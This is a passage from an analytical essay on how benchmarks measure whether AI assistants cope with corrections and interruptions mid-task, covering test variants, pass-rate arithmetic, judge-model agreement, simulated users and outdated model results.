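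Bayes' rule also requires a complete list of possibilities, which a conversation seldom provides. In a guessing game about animals, Filbry and colleagues had to let the model add and remove candidates after every question, and they acknowledge that this departs from strict Bayesian updating. If the assistant is weighing whether the shop has sold out of sea bass or the website is wrong, and the user mentions that the shop closes on Mondays, the assistant has to add an explanation it hadn't considered, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability to give it.

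Exact updating can also take more computation than it is worth. In the protein test, reasoning models often used thousands of tokens to recheck answers that were already correct. That may be worthwhile for a scientist choosing an expensive experiment, but someone choosing between sea bass and chicken would probably prefer a rough answer sooner.

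## How far can the scores be trusted?

If an assistant plans a bad dinner after the user cuts the budget from 80 pounds to 50, the change may not be the cause. The assistant might have planned a bad dinner even if the budget had been 50 pounds from the start.

### Four versions of one task

A tester can separate these explanations by running every task in four ways:

- Everything at the start: the user's first message gives the budget as 50 pounds.
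- No update: the user gives a budget of 80 pounds and never corrects it, but the tester still grades the menu against 50.
- Update between turns: the user mentions the new budget after the assistant has finished its explanation.
- Update midway: the user mentions it while the assistant is still explaining.

Suppose an assistant succeeds on 80 percent of tasks when it gets all the information at the start, 65 percent when an update arrives between turns, and 50 percent when the update arrives midway through its work. It fails a fifth of the tasks even when nothing changes. Having to revise lowers its success rate by 15 percentage points, and being interrupted lowers it by another 15. If it succeeds on only 10 percent when it never receives the update, most of the tasks depend on the new information.

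None of the main studies appears to have run all four.

| Study | Everything at the start | No update | Update between turns | Update midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoChain | No | No | 48 of 200 conversations | Yes |
| IHBench | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as a check | Partly | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| EgoUseBench | Yes | No | 98 of 200 tasks | Yes |
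| Laban and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The assistants failed 55 times even in EchoChain's uninterrupted control. EchoChain has no run that gives them all the information at the start, so it is unclear how many of those failures came from having to revise and how many from the difficulty of the tasks. A run without the update would also have shown that some assistants could have passed by ignoring the interruption. In the caffeine conversation, three of the four had already chosen a caffeine-free drink.

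IHBench's task-fulfilment scores fall as calls go on, but without uninterrupted calls of the same length for comparison, we can't tell whether the interruptions contribute to the decline. Zou and colleagues can show that an update helped, but not how much its late arrival hurt performance. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing an update between turns when they cut off the model's reasoning and put the correction in a user message, but the model still hadn't finished its answer. The large drops in performance they found could therefore come from the cut itself or from the outdated reasoning that stays in the context. Laban and colleagues measured how much performance drops when a task is spread over several messages, which is little evidence about the effect of interruptions.

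The scores may not follow the order in the example. In EgoUseBench, agents did better when a change arrived during the work than when it arrived after they had finished.

Each version also needs to be run more than once, because chance variation can be mistaken for an effect. Li and colleagues edited single replies in old conversations, then took 60 edits that had made a large difference and ran each twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. Across 237 conversations, editing one reply raised the score by an average of 14.8 points out of 100 over the recorded result. In a smaller set of 40, the average gain over a fresh replay with no edit was 8.5 points. The two sets differ, but a tester who had only the recorded results could easily have overstated the benefit. EchoChain's control has the same weakness if, as seems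 likely, Labelbox replayed only the failures.

### One mistake, several criteria

On EchoChain, Grok met 85.5 percent of the criteria but passed only 48.5 percent of the conversations, because a single missed criterion fails the whole conversation. If an assistant meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a conversation with n criteria with probability pⁿ. Grok's two figures fit together when 0.855ⁿ = 0.485, which gives

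n = log 0.485 / log 0.855 ≈ 4.6

Modi and colleagues don't report the average number of criteria, but their three published examples have five each. An assistant that gets six details in seven right would therefore fail about half of these conversations.

Failures tend to cluster because one mistake can fail several criteria. Gemini failed four criteria by dropping the coaching on the tagline when it wrote a follow-up sentence, and Grok failed three by switching to black tea. The table compares the actual pass rates with those we would expect if mistakes were independent and every conversation had five criteria.

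| Assistant | Criteria met | Expected to pass, if independent | Actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 85.5% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-realtime | 81.1% | 35.1% | 45.0% |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 78.1% | 29.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.4% | 16.5% |

GPT-realtime's mistakes cluster the most. It missed at least two criteria in 49 percent of its failed conversations, compared with the 37 percent expected if its mistakes were independent. Nova's figure was 43 percent, which matches what was expected for it. As a result, GPT-realtime leads Nova by 18.5 points in the share of conversations passed but by only 3 points in the share of criteria met. A developer could make the two assistants look very different or nearly equal by reporting only one of these figures.

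When a case passes only if every criterion is met, pass rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the number of criteria varies. An assistant that independently meets 90 percent of criteria would pass 73 percent of cases with three criteria, 59 percent with five and 4 percent with thirty. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark built from 209 conversations of 12 to 76 turns, with an average of about thirty criteria per case. GPT-5.5, the best of the 22 configurations tested, earned 77.2 percent of the weighted credit and met every criterion in 41.1 percent of its responses.

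Ye and colleagues also treat some mistakes as disqualifying. In one conversation, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for easy flowers to grow. An assistant that suggests lilies, which are toxic to cats, scores zero however good its other suggestions are. This seems better than counting all criteria equally, which would treat a danger to the user's cat the same as a minor flaw.

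### Whose replies are in the history?

A tester can write the whole conversation in advance and ask the model only for the last reply, or have the model write its own reply at every turn. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, calls the first kind of test static and the second interactive.

IHBench is static, since every model receives the same call up to the interruption. EchoChain combines static and live testing. One assistant, chosen at random, holds the conversation live. If the screening model flags a failure, the other three assistants receive the earlier messages as text and only the flagged exchange as audio, so they continue from the first assistant's replies rather than their own.

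A fixed history gives every model the same test, but the replies in it can also show the model how to answer. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) normally supplies good replies for all the earlier turns. In one task, the user gives an instruction and then a series of inputs, such as sentences to make more polite. In another, the model has to ask what an unclear request means. On both tasks, the scores of a small model, ChatGLM3-6B, rose from turn to turn when the history held the supplied replies, but gradually fell when it held the model's own.

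Bai and colleagues call the rise an illusory improvement. The supplied replies gave the model examples to copy, whereas its own early mistakes led to later ones. Partly for this reason, they use a conversation's lowest score as its overall score. They checked the effect on only one model, now very old, but the same could happen in any test that shows a model several perfect updates before asking for one more.

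More recent work suggests that live histories can greatly reduce accuracy in long conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that three models' accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. Accuracy stayed high when a verified summary of the current state replaced the dialogue. The summary both removed the models' earlier mistakes from the context and gave them a correct record, so the comparison can't show which helped more.

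In one Hy-MultiTurn case, a user revised a set of prices several times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept repeating old prices in its own replies and ended by reporting one that the user had replaced. A test with a fixed conversation history might have hidden this failure. Gemini earned 53.8 percent of the credit on this type of task, compared with 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, although the two models scored similarly on remembering early constraints.

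A model's own replies can also help it. When Li and colleagues replaced them with "Acknowledged", scores rose slightly on average, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calling software functions and fell by 13.3 for writing Python, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points overall. Using fixed replies could therefore favour one model and handicap another. Testers could run the same user messages once with fixed replies and once with the model's own, and report both scores. The fixed replies would be fairer for comparing models, and the model's own would be closer to what a user gets.

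### Can a model mark the answers?

IHBench relies on a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini. To check it, Tang and colleagues asked people to make the same decisions for five of the tested models, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, to grade the responses too. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one says yes. If two graders each passed half of the responses at random, they would agree half the time. Agreement of 75 percent would then give a kappa of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

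| Graders compared | Task fulfilment: agreement (κ) | Recovery quality: agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini and a person | 75% (0.51) | 71% (0.41) |
| Gemini 3 Flash and a person | 73% (0.45) | 74% (0.44) |
| Two people | 72% (0.43) | 73% (0.40) |
| GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | 87% (0.75) | 86% (0.70) |

The judge models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That agreement was only moderate, so a single verdict from a person or a model on whether an assistant recovered well is not very reliable.

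Rankings were much more stable. GPT-5.4-mini and the human graders ranked the five models in the same order for recovery quality, and their rankings for task fulfilment differed only in the order of two adjacent models. This is possible because random errors tend to cancel out over many decisions. But those two models scored within a few points of each other, so the study doesn't support using the scores to rank models that are this close.

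The two judge models agreed with each other far more than either did with people. Tang and colleagues point out that each person graded only about 20 responses, so differences between individuals add noise. The judge models might also share habits that people don't have. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have several people grade each response and compare each judge model with the majority. If agreement rose to the level seen between the two models, noise would explain the gap.

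The people also saw a language model's summary of each call, while the judge normally saw everything. GPT-5.4-mini gave similar verdicts when it had only the summary. Still, if a summary left out a detail the assistant had forgotten, neither a person nor a judge reading it would have known that the assistant forgot it.

Absolute scores depend on the choice of judge. Gemini 3 Flash judged recovery quality more leniently than GPT-5.4-mini did. By Tang and colleagues' fitted line, a model that passed 60 percent of the time with GPT-5.4-mini as judge would pass about 68 percent with Gemini. Ye and colleagues used three judges and found almost identical rankings, but one model's score varied by 8.7 points between judges.

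Judge models seem to agree better with people when the questions are narrower. Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge*, a spoken version of the MultiChallenge test, uses yes-or-no criteria that each check one precise requirement, and its judge model agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.87. EchoChain relies on human graders but gives no figure for how often two of them would agree.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

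Language models play the user in many of these tests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how well they do this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They gave 165 tasks from τ-bench, an established test of customer-service agents, to 451 people and 31 simulators. Each person or simulator played an airline or shop customer and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with human users and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose simulators made its job easier. They tended to give names, order numbers and other details all at once, while a person might only say they wanted to return something. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. When the agent made a mistake, simulators were more likely to suggest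 another approach than to complain.

Stronger models weren't reliably better at simulating users. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made GPT-5-mini more lifelike in some ways but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

The people also differed from ordinary customers because they were paid to act out written instructions. Someone who forgot a detail or lost interest could have lowered the agent's success rate even if the agent made no mistake. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable to simulators, and concludes that well-designed ones can be an effective and cheap substitute for people.

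Simulated users could also make a test too hard. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, the user reveals one detail at a time and never objects to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite fault.

Labelbox checked that the cloned voices in EchoChain sounded human, but not that people interrupt the way the simulated user does, which is always with new information and without having heard the answer. A small study of people using the same assistants for the same tasks would help check this, especially if it recorded when they interrupted.

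Synthetic speech may also inflate the assistants' scores. Scale Labs reports that most models did better on AudioMultiChallenge when synthetic speech replaced its recordings of 47 people, which include hesitations and background noise. EchoChain and IHBench both use synthetic speech for the user.

### Recovery or general ability?

A test of interruptions would be of little use if it only ranked models by overall capability, so Tang and colleagues checked by running all 27 of their configurations on AudioMultiChallenge. The benchmark has 452 conversations of three to eight turns and covers four abilities: using earlier details, following standing instructions, staying consistent, and handling spoken corrections. The earlier turns are fixed, and a model passes only if its final reply meets every criterion.

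The four AudioMultiChallenge scores correlated strongly with each other, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.93. IHBench's task-fulfilment score had an average correlation of 0.71 with the other five scores in the comparison, so it seems to measure much the same thing. Recovery quality had the lowest average of the six, at 0.56. A correlation of 0.56 means one score accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in the other. Tang and colleagues conclude that recovery is a largely separate ability.

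That may be right, but 27 configurations provide less evidence than 27 unrelated models would. Six of the models appear twice with different reasoning settings, which leaves 21 distinct models, and 19 of the configurations come from OpenAI or Google. Even with 27 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.56 would have an uncertainty range of about 0.2 to 0.8.

Random error also lowers correlations. Most of the closed models' recovery scores lie between 58 and 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points each, so random error could easily change their order. Some of the apparent independence may also come from how models respond to the filler "mm-hm". Gemini 2.5 models usually resumed correctly after it and GPT models seldom did, whatever their other abilities. Tang and colleagues could test this by recalculating the correlation without the filler cases. If it rose to about 0.7, the separate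 ability would mostly be the ability to finish an interrupted sentence.

Two text benchmarks give some support to the idea that different skills are involved. In Hy-MultiTurn, tracking revised values had rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.64 with four of the other five abilities. Li and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 scored best when given a whole task at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell less when the task was spread over several messages. With only five models, this second result is weak evidence, and the small Qwen3-14B's score still fell the most.

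### Results from older models

Many of the findings come from models that their developers have since replaced. The table lists some of the newest models behind each result.

| Finding | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| No voice assistant passes half of EchoChain | GPT-realtime (August 2025), Gemini Live 2.5 Flash, Grok Voice Agent, Nova Sonic 2 |
| Late corrections disrupt a model's reasoning | Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS, Magistral Small 1.2 |
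| Web agents fail many tasks after an update | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Outdated values crowd out current ones in PI-LLM | Models available by May 2025 |
| Models give too much weight to disagreement | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o |
| Scores fall when a task is spread over several turns | GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 |
| Voice assistants leave items out after an interruption | GPT-Live, Gemini 3.8 Live, Grok Voice 3.0 |

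The finding that models score lower when a task is spread over several turns has held up best. In Li and colleagues' rerun, the loss was 19.3 points for GPT-4o and 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the newer model's loss was less than a third smaller.

EchoChain's pass rates are probably the most out of date. On AudioMultiChallenge, GPT-realtime scores 23.5 percent and version 1.5 scores 29.9 percent. Gemini 3 Pro led with 54.7 percent when the benchmark came out, and Gemini 4 Neon now scores 72.6 percent. Nobody interrupts the model in that test, so these gains may not carry over to EchoChain. Gemini's results after "mm-hm" in IHBench also show that a newer model can be worse at recovering.
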